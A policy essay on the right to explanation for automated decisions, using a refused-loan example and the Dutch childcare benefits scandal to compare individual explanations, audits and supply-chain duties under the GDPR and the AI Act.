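A company's method could pass a test with planted errors by picking up clues to where they are. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, another part of the log revealed which step contained the planted error, and Guo and colleagues had to remove that information before testing. Passing also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on real mistakes, as the gap between 80.9% and 31.0% shows.

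Comparing several methods is useful mainly when they disagree. If passing shares back through the chain assigns the bureau no share, but a replay shows that correcting the debt was necessary for approval, the auditor knows to check the choice of comparison customer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because similar methods make similar mistakes. For example, in the accidents that were nobody's fault, all three ways of questioning a language model produced a culprit every time.

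Finally, the attribution should state what remains uncertain and, where possible, give a range or a condition instead of a single answer. Suppose the bureau has deleted the applicant's old file and nobody can establish her correct score. With the flag removed, the lender's sum is the score plus 25, so the lender would have approved the loan if the correct score was at least 35. The auditor can certify this without knowing the score, and the court can decide whether other evidence, such as a score the bureau sent to another bank that week, makes a score of at least 35 likely.

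## Choosing between individual requests and audits

The methods described so far explain one decision, and only after someone contests it. If the bureau has attached strangers' debts to a thousand files, either a thousand people have to notice that something is wrong, or someone has to examine all the files together. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good case for comparing these two routes because parents asked for reasons individually for years, and investigators later studied the whole system.

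### How the Dutch tax authority selected families

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. The tax authority pays the money in advance and works out the final entitlement later. In 2013 it introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the process, largely from the findings of the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary inquiry:

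1. The model learned from past applications that the authority had classified as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and added them up.
2. The authority approved low-risk applications automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and stopped the family's payments immediately.
3. The official could not see why the score was high, but could label the parent a fraudster. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid.
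4. If a parent with that label had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to reclaim benefits even when an accusation was wrong. Officials also searched by nationality outside the model. After one alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

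In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros over its use of dual nationality data, which it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). A second fine, over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, was 3.7 million euros (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022), or less than 14 euros for each person on the list.

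Compensation has cost far more. The government told the Dutch parliament that by the end of 2025 it had assessed more than 69,000 applications for redress and paid over 1.7 billion euros, with an average of about 40,400 euros per recognised parent (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

### What one parent's file could have shown

Suppose the model selects everyone with at least 12 points, and a Ghanaian mother scores 14, including 3 for not being a Dutch citizen. An official then finds a missing signature and reclaims 9,000 euros from her.

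The authority could tell her that it reclaimed the money because of the missing signature. That would be an accurate individual decision explanation, but it would not explain why anyone was reading her contract. An account of the whole decision chain would add that the model selected her, and that it would not have done so if she had scored 11 points. Her citizenship, the missing signature, and the rule requiring full repayment when a signature is missing were all but-for causes of the demand for 9,000 euros.

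One honest answer of this kind could have exposed the use of nationality soon after 2013, but the data protection authority did not officially establish it until July 2020. This is a strong argument for an individual right, at least when a discriminatory factor appears explicitly in the model.

Amnesty International points out that the GDPR gave the wrong parents the right to meaningful information about the system's logic. The right covered parents whom the system approved automatically but not those it selected for an official's review, because a human had taken part in their cases. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling weakens this reading. The mother's payments stopped when the system selected her, before any official had reviewed her case, so she could now argue that the score itself was the decision.

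Other countries had already written broader rules. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a 2017 French decree that covers administrative decisions even when an algorithm only assists an official. On request, the administration must explain "the degree and the mode of contribution" of the algorithm to the decision, the data and their source, and the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights in the person's own case. This comes closer to system-level causal attribution than anything in the GDPR. It would have entitled the mother to learn about the 3 points, although an authority would probably object that publishing its fraud criteria helps fraudsters.

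### Patterns across many files

The mother could not have learned how often the model selected families like hers, even from a complete account of her own case, because working that out requires the files of families it did not select. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues more generally in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people cannot judge whether an opaque decision discriminated against them.

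The difficulty remains when the model can be inspected but contains no suspicious factor. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own past admissions as examples. Those admissions decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. The Dutch model also learned from officials' past classifications, so deleting the citizenship question might not have made it neutral. Other factors could have stood in for citizenship.

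The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the pattern directly, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In early 2021 the Institute had received several dozen complaints of discrimination. It requested data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, not only the people who complained, and compared people of Dutch and foreign descent.

The Institute expressed the differences as odds ratios. Suppose a model selects 100 of 1,000 families of foreign descent and 20 of 1,000 families of Dutch descent. The odds of selection are 100 to 900 for the first group and 20 to 980 for the second, and dividing one by the other gives 5.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. These are the Institute's results:

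| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for a high allowance and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF, an anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | (cancelled) |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |
| "Calculator" | 1.69 | 1.19 |

All the differences were statistically significant, though the Institute advised caution about the blacklist figures because it had to estimate them from benefit recipients alone. It concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination on grounds of race or ethnicity.

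The figures show that people of foreign descent fared worse at every stage, but not why. The ratio of 5.74 combines the effect of the citizenship question with the effects of income, family size and everything else that differed between the groups. To separate them, an auditor could rerun the stored model on every application with the citizenship answer set to "yes". If the model had originally selected 1,000 non-Dutch families and the rerun selected only 600 of them, 400 of the selections depended on that answer. The auditor would still have to examine the other factors for the remaining 600.

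This is a system-level causal attribution for a whole population, and it needs the same input data and old model versions as an attribution for one person. The mother cannot tell from an odds ratio whether she was one of the 400. A comparison of groups also would not find the stranger's debt in the loan applicant's file, unless such errors affected one group more than another.

### The burden on the person who asks

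Edwards and Veale think a right to explanation wrongly relies on individuals, who have to notice a bad decision, request an explanation, understand it and then challenge the decision. They observe that even ordinary requests for one's own data take a lot of time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Most people have little access to legal aid, and data protection authorities lack staff and technical expertise.

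Edwards and Veale also argue that explanations may not reveal the fault, because designers rarely write discrimination into a system on purpose and a biased pattern may become visible only across all its users. By then the explanation comes too late for many of them. Edwards and Veale call this danger a "transparency fallacy", in which the right to an explanation gives the impression that the law has solved the problem while nothing improves. They compare it to online consent, which began as a protection and became a formality that mainly serves companies.

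The Dutch parents' experience supports much of this. They did ask, often repeatedly, and the authority ignored them. Low-income families received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay and the least money to spend on a dispute.

But a few determined people can help everyone else. Individual claimants brought the cases in which the Court of Justice ruled on credit scores and on the content of explanations. Several dozen complaints were enough to prompt the Institute's study of all recipients. Legislators can also spare people from having to ask by requiring an organisation to send the explanation with every refusal. The objection is therefore strongest against a right that people must know about and invoke, and that nobody else enforces.

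For a system-level attribution, the objection implies that the applicant should get only a short statement of which inputs to check. The full trace is more useful to someone with the time and skill to test it.

### Reasons for contesting and planning

Defenders of the right to an explanation start from what people need when an institution has power over them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to understand the rules that apply to them so they can plan their lives, and to know what went wrong so they can hold the institution to account. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focus on a right to contest AI decisions, drawing on the due process tradition. On this view, an audit cannot replace an explanation, because a person whose benefits have stopped is entitled to answer the case against her.

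In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) describe the problem as unequal information. The decision-maker knows, or can find out, far more than the person affected, who therefore struggles even to say what she disputes. They want the right to be a pillar of AI regulation, but concede that access to data does not help people who cannot interpret it or act on it.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject a legal right, because a need does not by itself justify the burden of meeting it. Vredenburgh's own framing requires weighing the need against that burden. The burden is easier to justify for a decision about a family's main source of childcare money than for a film recommendation, so this argument supports a right limited to serious decisions.

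Planning and contesting also require different amounts of causal detail. A parent who wants to avoid trouble next year needs to know that the contract must be signed. The loan applicant who wants to overturn a refusal needs to know about both the debt and the fraud flag, including where each came from. The main reason to trace causes upstream is to help people contest decisions, since few applicants can plan around another company's record matching.

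### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shares the defenders' aims but doubts that explanations can achieve them. People want explanations to check that a decision was fair, to protect their autonomy and to assess wider social harm. To serve these purposes, an explanation must identify a "difference maker", in effect a but-for cause, at the right level of detail.

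Her example is a mortgage refusal based on a lack of long-term loan history. The applicant may reasonably ask why the lender considers loan history. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for refusal. So assessing fairness sometimes requires knowing why a factor is used, as well as which factor it is.

Taylor raises three objections to a right to such explanations. First, nobody can reliably extract difference makers from the most complex systems. Second, an algorithm has no reasons of its own, so asking it for reasons makes little more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Third, a right that covered the institution's reasons would require more openness from banks and other organisations than anyone ever required of bank managers. She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their effects.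 If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is enough to justify acting against it.

The first objection is weak for the lender's sum and the Dutch points system, because someone with access could recalculate the result, but it is much stronger for agents that behave differently on every run. The second objection is right about algorithms, but people at the tax authority chose to use citizenship as a risk factor, and they could have explained why. Taylor considers this possibility and replies that organisations usually hide their reasons. A law can change that, and she accepts that it would be reasonable to ask a company for its reasons once it became more open.

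Her third objection, about cost, is harder to answer. A duty to trace decisions across several companies would cost more than the right she discusses, so its supporters have to show that the extra information prevents or corrects enough harm.

Judging systems by outcomes also has limits. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy. Knowing the ratio of 5.74 would not have helped the mother recover her 9,000 euros. The tax authority also could not have worked out from the ratio what to change, because the fault could lie in the model, in officials' searches or in the repayment rules. Outcome tests are a good way to find out that a system needs investigating. Someone then has to do the causal analysis that Taylor hoped to avoid, although they can do it in an audit instead of in a letter to every applicant.

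### Justification in place of technical explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski rejects technical explanations for consumers but wants the right to an explanation to be read broadly. He argues that explanation methods arose to help developers improve their models, whereas a consumer needs knowledge she can act on. A list of weights doesn't give her that, so a company that supplies one complies with the law only on paper, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

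His alternative comes from a distinction in philosophy between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, yet they cannot justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard.

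A justification would give the loan applicant a factual claim that she can refute, such as "you have an unpaid debt to this company." An explanation like "the bureau gave you 30 points" leaves her nothing to deny. Requiring a justification would also exclude some reasons that a model might use. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog ownership correlates negatively with creditworthiness. A lender could truthfully cite dog ownership to explain a refusal, but would struggle to justify the refusal under the new credit directive, which limits the assessment to relevant information about a consumer's finances.

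However, the Dutch case exposes a serious weakness. The authority could have justified its decision to the mother by writing that the rules require a signature, her contract had none, and she must therefore repay the money. Every step might have been legally correct at the time. But the discrimination lay in how she came to the official's attention. That belongs to the context of discovery, which a justification can leave out.

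The objection is stronger if a language model writes the justification, as Górski suggests one could. He admits that such models may present false information as fact, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules. Rules can keep the argument consistent, but they do not ensure that the stated reasons produced the decision. A legislator who adopts Górski's standard should therefore require the justification to agree with the trace and to state how the organisation selected the person for scrutiny. The causal attribution can then be used to check the reasons, and the applicant need not read all of it.

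### What each instrument reveals

Much of the disagreement comes from asking one instrument to do several jobs. The main options differ in what they reveal, who learns it and when:

| Instrument | What it can reveal | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual request | Why one person got one result, and errors in her data | That person | After the decision |
| Impact assessment | Foreseeable faults in the design | The organisation, sometimes a regulator | Before use, and after changes |
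| Audit of many cases | Differences between groups and recurring errors | The auditor, and the public if it publishes | Once there are enough decisions |
| Collective complaint | A fault that many people share | A regulator or court, then the group | After someone notices |
| Regulator's access | Records, code and internal instructions | The regulator | Whenever it investigates |

Of these, only an impact assessment can protect the first person affected. Anyone reading the list of Dutch risk factors in 2013 could have questioned the citizenship entry before the model scored any families. Amnesty International found that the tax authority never assessed the risks to human rights, and wants such assessments to be compulsory. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, but Edwards and Veale note that organisations need not publish it and that the binding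 text does not expressly mention discrimination. An assessment also depends on what its writers can foresee. The lender could hardly have predicted that the bureau would confuse two people with the same name.

Audits avoid this problem by examining real decisions, but they need data that organisations may not have or may not be allowed to keep. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Keeping them was unlawful, yet an auditor measuring discrimination needs this kind of information. One solution is to give the auditor separate, restricted access. The Institute's team worked inside the tax authority's own computer systems, so the data never left. Edwards and Veale similarly propose secure depositories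 where outsiders could examine models and data.

Collective complaints move the work from individuals to organisations that have lawyers. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and lets member states allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. Since Edwards and Veale wrote, the EU has also adopted Directive (EU) 2020/1828 on representative actions, which covers breaches of the GDPR. The directive applies to infringements by traders, so it would help refused borrowers more than benefit claimants. An organisation acting for either group still needs access to the system's data to prove a pattern.

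Regulators can demand that access, but may take years to use it. Amnesty International blames the Dutch failure partly on fragmented oversight and partly on the tax authority's secrecy towards the bodies that supervised it. Amnesty's *Profiled without protection* (2024) finds the same lack of proactive oversight in a later Dutch case, in which the student finance agency DUO used a discriminatory algorithm.

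### Letting one request open a wider inquiry

The Institute's study suggests a way to combine these instruments. Individual complaints prompted the Institute to investigate, and data on all recipients revealed the pattern. Because of that finding, the tax authority now has to prove in each complaint before the Institute that it did not discriminate, so a parent no longer has to demonstrate a pattern that her own file could never show.

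A legislator could turn this sequence into a rule but would have to choose what triggers the inquiry. Counting complaints is simple but slow. If one affected person in a hundred complains, an authority that waits for thirty complaints will not act until the fault has affected about 3,000 people. The people least able to complain will also be missing from the count.

A better trigger is a single confirmed error with a cause that could repeat. In the loan example, the trace shows that the bureau attached a debt to a file with a different year of birth. If the matching software ignores birth years, the same thing has probably happened to others. The bureau can find every match with conflicting years in one query, without waiting for anyone else to complain. It can then correct those files and inform the lenders that received the scores. By contrast, a typing error by one employee would not justify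 searching every file.

This makes a system-level attribution valuable to people who never asked for one. With it, the bureau and its regulator know which step failed, and therefore where to look for more cases, rather than only that one score was wrong. The first applicant still needs her own correction promptly. The Institute waited about five months for each of its first two sets of data, and nobody should have to wait that long for a loan or a benefit because her complaint turned out to matter to others.

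The trigger also gives companies a reason to settle early. A bureau that wants to avoid a search could delete the debt as a courtesy, admit nothing and close the case. The duty to search therefore has to depend on the error and its cause, whether or not the complaint continues. Because some faults produce no complaints, a regulator still needs to examine random samples of decisions, including approvals. If the Dutch authority had approved Dutch parents' contracts despite missing signatures, only a sample of approved files would have shown it.

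## Deciding whether deployers should carry the duty

Someone has to put together the system-level account, whether an applicant or an auditor asks for it. For the refused loan, this means getting records from the bureau and the vendor, rerunning the lender's formula with both errors corrected, and writing to the applicant. The lender is the obvious candidate, because the new credit directive already requires it to explain its own assessment and Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to explain theirs. It is harder to decide whether the lender should also have to find out what happened inside the bureau and the vendor.

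The lender counts as the deployer here because it makes the decision, even if it could argue under the AI Act that it does not use the scoring model.

### Reasons to start with the deployer

The lender chose this bureau and this vendor and can replace them, while the applicant had no say in either choice. The lender also set the rule that combines their outputs, in which a flag subtracts 20 points and approval requires 60. Neither supplier can work out how its mistake affected her application without knowing that rule.

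The applicant already deals with the lender, which has her address and her application. The vendor received only an account number and a case number, so she would have to prove her identity to it. A lender that must answer for its suppliers also has a reason to choose ones that keep good records, and to require their cooperation by contract before any dispute arises.

If nobody has this duty, each company can say that another is responsible. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem as one of four barriers to accountability that computers create. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies her analysis to machine learning. SCHUFA shifted responsibility in this way when it told OQ that its customers made the decisions.

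Existing case law supports only part of a deployer duty. Cobbe and colleagues note that the Court of Justice has held that a company using someone else's platform keeps its own data protection obligations. But the Court has also held that controllers are not typically responsible for stages before or after those they influence. A duty based on these rulings would cover the lender's formula but not the bureau's record matching.

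*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes further and calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one company in a supply chain responsible for an outcome that several produced. It would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the AI user's duties. By those criteria, the bureau should answer for the stranger's debt and the vendor should answer for the flag.

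This is a good argument about who is at fault, but a much weaker one about who should explain the decision. A lender can collect and pass on the bureau's answer without accepting blame for the bureau's mistake, much as a shop can handle a warranty claim for a manufacturer. Most objections to a deployer duty weaken once the law separates the duty to explain from liability for the error.

### What consumer organisations want from deployers

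In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations, puts the duty on deployers and wants Commission guidelines to spell it out. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation, which a deployer can read as requiring one only on request. BEUC wants deployers to explain every automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects without being asked. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short fixed period.

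BEUC also proposes that the explanation should enable a consumer to recognise an infringement, such as biased data, a lack of proper validation or human oversight that existed only on paper. The consumer could then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC bases this standard on the Court of Justice's reasoning that people need the relevant facts to decide whether to seek a remedy. BEUC's proposed disclosures include the specific personal data, "other input elements" and how the deployer used them to reach the outcome.

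For the refused loan, this would mean the applicant receives a letter naming the income, the score of 30 and the flag without requesting it. That is an improvement if she does not know she has a right to ask.

But BEUC does not ask deployers for causal attribution, which would mean tracing an input to the company that supplied it, working out how several systems combined, or calculating what the outcome would have been with correct inputs. Yet its test seems to require some of this. The lender can say whether an employee reviewed the refusal, but only the bureau knows whether anyone validated its matching software, and BEUC does not explain how the lender would find out. The bureau's model could also pass every check on BEUC's list and still base a score on a stranger's debt. Using that debt breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle, so a generous reading of "infringement" would cover it, but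 the lender would first have to learn of the error.

### What suppliers already have to pass on

Suppliers of high-risk systems do owe some information down the chain. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the contents. Several items could bear on the loan:

| The instructions must include | What the lender might learn |
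|---|---|
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights | That record matching can confuse people who share a name |
| The expected level of accuracy, and what may affect it | How far to trust scores in general |
| Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | Whether it can get reasons for a score of 30 |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | How to read the scoring record, if it holds one |

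All of this describes the system. None of it tells the lender that the bureau attached debt D-88 to this applicant's file.

A further gap is that Article 13(1) requires a system to be transparent enough for providers and deployers to meet their obligations "set out in Section 3" of Chapter III, while the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. A provider can therefore argue that it never had to design its system so that deployers could answer Article 86 requests. The items on explaining and interpreting output weaken this argument, but they apply only "where applicable". If the bureau runs the model itself and sells finished scores, it can also say that it is both provider and deployer, in which case it owes the instructions only to itself.

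Further up the supply chain, Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on the help it needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows one exemption, for suppliers that release their product under a free and open-source licence, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model.

The agreement benefits the provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, adds that a supplier must meet a request only if the provider needs the information for a specific obligation. The bureau could ask the debt collection agency how it checks identities, because the bureau must manage the risks of its own system. It would have a weaker basis for asking who owes D-88, since the Act does not require providers to explain individual decisions. The agency therefore shares information with the bureau for one purpose,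 and the bureau shares information with the lender for another, but neither purpose is to give the applicant an explanation.

The 2026 amendments improved Article 25(2), which covers companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one and so become its provider. The original provider must now give them technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Oddly, a lender that repurposes a general chatbot to score applicants would gain these rights, but one that sensibly buys a purpose-built credit model would not. The chatbot's maker can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

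### How far a deployer can see

The most basic objection, raised in *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, is that an organisation cannot disclose information it has no access to. The limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon applies to the lender too. A chain may also change each time it runs, because one service's output can determine which service receives the data next. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still finds the empirical research on who supplies whom relatively underdeveloped.

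Schnurr observes that a company using a model through an API, a connection to software on someone else's servers, typically cannot see the logs on those servers either.

These points rule out a duty to know everything, but a legislator can still require companies to ask their suppliers for information. Schnurr compares two ways to organise these requests under Article 25(4). In a bilateral arrangement, the company at the end of the supply chain contacts every supplier itself, including its suppliers' suppliers. In a chain-based arrangement, it contacts only its direct suppliers, who then contact their own.

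A chain requires far fewer agreements than bilateral arrangements. Suppose 100 lenders use the same three suppliers, and each supplier has four suppliers of its own. Under bilateral arrangements, every lender needs 3 + 12 = 15 agreements, or 1,500 in total. With a chain, the lenders need 300 and their suppliers 12, for a total of 312. The lender also doesn't need to know in advance that the collection agency exists. It asks the bureau about the score, the bureau asks the agency about the debt, and the agency looks up the original contract.

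Schnurr prefers the chain for much the same reasons, but would limit it. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4), and a supplier could generally rule out high-risk uses in its terms. Further upstream, duties would depend on what each supplier had agreed with its own suppliers. If the bureau's contract with the agency says nothing about identity checks, the explanation would stop there. The policy centre that published the paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would receive many such requests, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. For individual explanations, I see no good alternative to a statutory duty that continues past the first contract.

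### Small firms and take-it-or-leave-it contracts

The argument from contracts holds only if the lender can negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI services sold on standard "take-it-or-leave-it" terms, under which the seller disclaims liability and may change or withdraw the service at will. Each customer depends on the seller far more than the seller depends on that customer. Cobbe and colleagues analyse how the market works and do not count refused requests, but their analysis also applies to credit scoring, since a small lender can hardly threaten to leave the country's largest bureau.

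In discussing the draft AI Act, Cobbe and colleagues also warned that if the law ignores this imbalance, companies responsible for things they cannot control have an incentive to pretend to comply, while the company that does control them escapes responsibility. For example, a small lender that must explain the bureau's matching but cannot find out how it works would probably copy a confident explanation from the bureau's brochure and send it to the applicant.

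The remedy is to give the lender a statutory right to the records, which the supplier's standard terms cannot remove. Article 25(4) allows the Commission's AI Office to publish model contract terms, but these are voluntary, and a supplier that can dictate its own terms has little reason to adopt them.

Deployers are responsible for some of the gaps. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need to name a reviewer, document that person's authority to decide, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A small lender can keep those records on its own.

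### What the duty might cost

Most published cost figures cover something other than this duty. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost European businesses 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025, and 31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to 400,000 euros to comply for one high-risk product.

CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study for the Commission supplied the numbers, replied that the Center had misused them. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up from scratch, plus 71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to 401,400 euros, close to the Center's figure. But a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system, and the requirement applies only to providers.

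According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of a quality system out of the official assessment because most companies making AI already had one. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a later figure from the German AI Association of 300,000 euros a year in operating costs, and the same passage mentions more than 200,000 euros for certification. None of these figures measures what it costs a lender to explain a refusal.

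An invented example at least shows what the cost would depend on. Suppose any lender pays 50,000 euros a year to link its records to those of its suppliers, a full account of one decision costs 200 euros in staff time across the three companies, and 2% of refused applicants ask for one.

| Cost per refusal | Small lender (2,000 refusals a year) | Large lender (200,000 refusals a year) |
|---|---|---|
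| Linking records | €25 | €0.25 |
| Full accounts for 2% of refusals | €4 | €4 |
| Total | €29 | €4.25 |
| Total if every refusal gets a full account | €225 | €200.25 |

The small lender's main problem is the fixed cost, which a common record format or a service run by the bureau could spread over many lenders. The last row is a reason to limit BEUC's proposal. Software can put the score, the flag and their sources into every refusal letter for almost nothing, but the lender should investigate its suppliers only when someone contests the result.

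Low stakes are a fair reason to require less. The Austrian phone contract was worth 10 euros a month, so a 200-euro investigation would cost more than the contract brings in over a year. However, a lender may later refuse the customer a mortgage because of the same credit file. For small contracts, it would make sense to require the bureau to check the file, without requiring the phone company to do the full reconstruction.

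Uncertainty also accounts for part of the cost, and the Commission can reduce it. GBIC, the German banking associations' joint committee, told legislators that whether the Act was feasible depended largely on clear operational guidelines and realistic transition periods. The European Commission acknowledged, when it proposed the 2026 amendments, that missing standards and guidance could raise costs significantly. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the resulting delay. But *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they mainly bought time.

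The Commission must still issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, but the draft it published in May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Banks have so far had little official text on explanations to object to.

### Avoidance, gaming and human decisions

Companies might respond to an expensive duty by giving up useful systems. Schnurr raises a similar concern about suppliers, which may keep their products out of high-risk uses if the information duties look uncertain or excessive. Schnurr's example is medical treatment, where losing a good tool could do serious harm. Schnurr gives no figures on how often this happens, and experience in consumer credit suggests that the effect need not be large. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since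 the 1970s, and they still rely heavily on credit scores. But giving those reasons demands much less than a system-level account, so the comparison is limited.

A lender seems more likely to move the decision outside the rules than to abandon the technology. It could replace a model with a formula that does not count as AI, have an employee sign every refusal, or buy a finished score and call the bureau the deployer. Each tactic exploits a definition that depends on the technology or on how much a human did. A duty that applies to all credit refusals, however the lender reaches them, is much harder to avoid.

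It would also answer the complaint that human decisions face no such standard. An employee who refuses an applicant on a hunch leaves almost no record of why, and a law that burdened only documented systems would encourage decisions made that way. There are still reasons to expect more from an automated chain. Its records can be kept at little extra cost, and one fault in the bureau's matching software can affect thousands of people, while one employee's bad judgement usually affects fewer. But the American rule on credit covers human decisions too, and I see no reason why a refused applicant's right to know about a stranger's debt should depend on whether a person or a system added up the points.

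Explanations could also help people game the system. If the vendor tells people that it flags account numbers within two digits of one on its fraud list, a fraudster can open accounts until one differs by three digits. Disclosing the lender's own formula carries a similar risk, because an applicant who knows she needs an income of 3,000 euros may be tempted to claim falsely that she earns it.

The risk that disclosure will help people cheat is much smaller for the information that matters most in a contested case. An applicant cannot cheat the bureau by proving that a debt belongs to someone born in 1971. The vendor can tell an applicant that her account number resembled a suspicious one, and invite her to prove that the account is hers, without revealing the two-digit limit, which a regulator can still inspect. Disclosure helps cheats mainly when it covers general rules and the company does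 not verify what people tell it, so the objection supports withholding some thresholds but not the source of an error.

### Four ways to allocate the duty

The choice is wider than whether deployers should explain everything or nothing. These four arrangements would give the loan applicant different results:

| Who owes the account | What the applicant receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lender alone | The sum, the score, the flag and the result for other values | The lender cannot make its suppliers explain |
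| Each company for its own step | Three accounts, including the debt and the similar account number | Nobody has to combine the corrections |
| The lender as single contact, with a right to suppliers' records | One account naming both errors and the corrected sum of 70 | The lender depends on its suppliers' honesty |
| A regulator | The same account from an outsider | Delay and staffing |

Making the lender alone responsible for explanations is simple, and it pushes lenders to choose cooperative suppliers. It works best for a large bank that can demand records as a condition of doing business. A small lender can't make that demand, so it copies its explanation from the supplier's brochure.

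If each company explains its own step, every explanation comes from the company that knows the facts, and no company has to show its records to another. The Court of Justice's rulings have led to roughly this arrangement. But the bureau and the vendor can each truthfully report that its own error did not change the decision, so the applicant has to combine the two corrections herself, using a formula that belongs to a third company.

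Under the third arrangement, she contests the refusal with the lender and deals with nobody else:

1. The lender sends case number L-2041 to the bureau and the vendor.
2. Each checks the data it used, asking its own suppliers where necessary.
3. The bureau replies that the correct score is 45 because it had attached another person's debt. The vendor replies that it has withdrawn the flag because only a similar account number had triggered it.
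4. The lender calculates 45 + 25 = 70, tells the applicant that both errors together caused the refusal, and reconsiders the loan.

The lender needs only corrected outputs and short reasons from its suppliers, so it never sees the stranger's name or the fraud list. Each company is responsible for what it controls. The lender has to request this information, combine it and explain the decision, and each supplier is responsible for the accuracy of its reply.

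The bureau could still reply that it found nothing wrong, and the lender would have no way to check. The applicant has some protection because she can use her own right of access to see the file. A lender also generally wants to lend to someone who scores 70, so it has a commercial reason to find the errors. But a single contact is a poor investigator when it gains from the mistake. An insurer that has refused a claim saves money if the refusal stands, and the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

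A regulator has no such interest, and it can demand records that companies would not show one another. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give highly sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer, but notes that Article 25(4) does not by itself provide a legal basis for this. The regulator's capacity is the greater problem. If 2% of the large lender's refused applicants contest the decision, the regulator would have 4,000 cases a year from that lender alone. At five hours each, they would take 20,000 hours, the work of about twelve full-time employees.

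The third arrangement is therefore the best default for credit. The regulator should take over when a supplier refuses to answer or claims secrecy, and should get involved sooner in areas such as benefits and insurance, where the deployer may profit from an error.

Agents need one exception, under which the deployer carries the whole duty for what its agent finds on the web. When the lender's agent finds a bankruptcy article, the lender has no contract with the publisher, and the publisher does not know that anyone used the article to assess a loan. Schnurr doubts that written agreements are feasible for connections that arise only while a system is running. A right to the publisher's records would not help much anyway, because the publisher knows nothing about the applicant. The lender decided to let its agent search the web, so its duty should include saving what the agent read and checking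 that the bankrupt person is the applicant before relying on the article.

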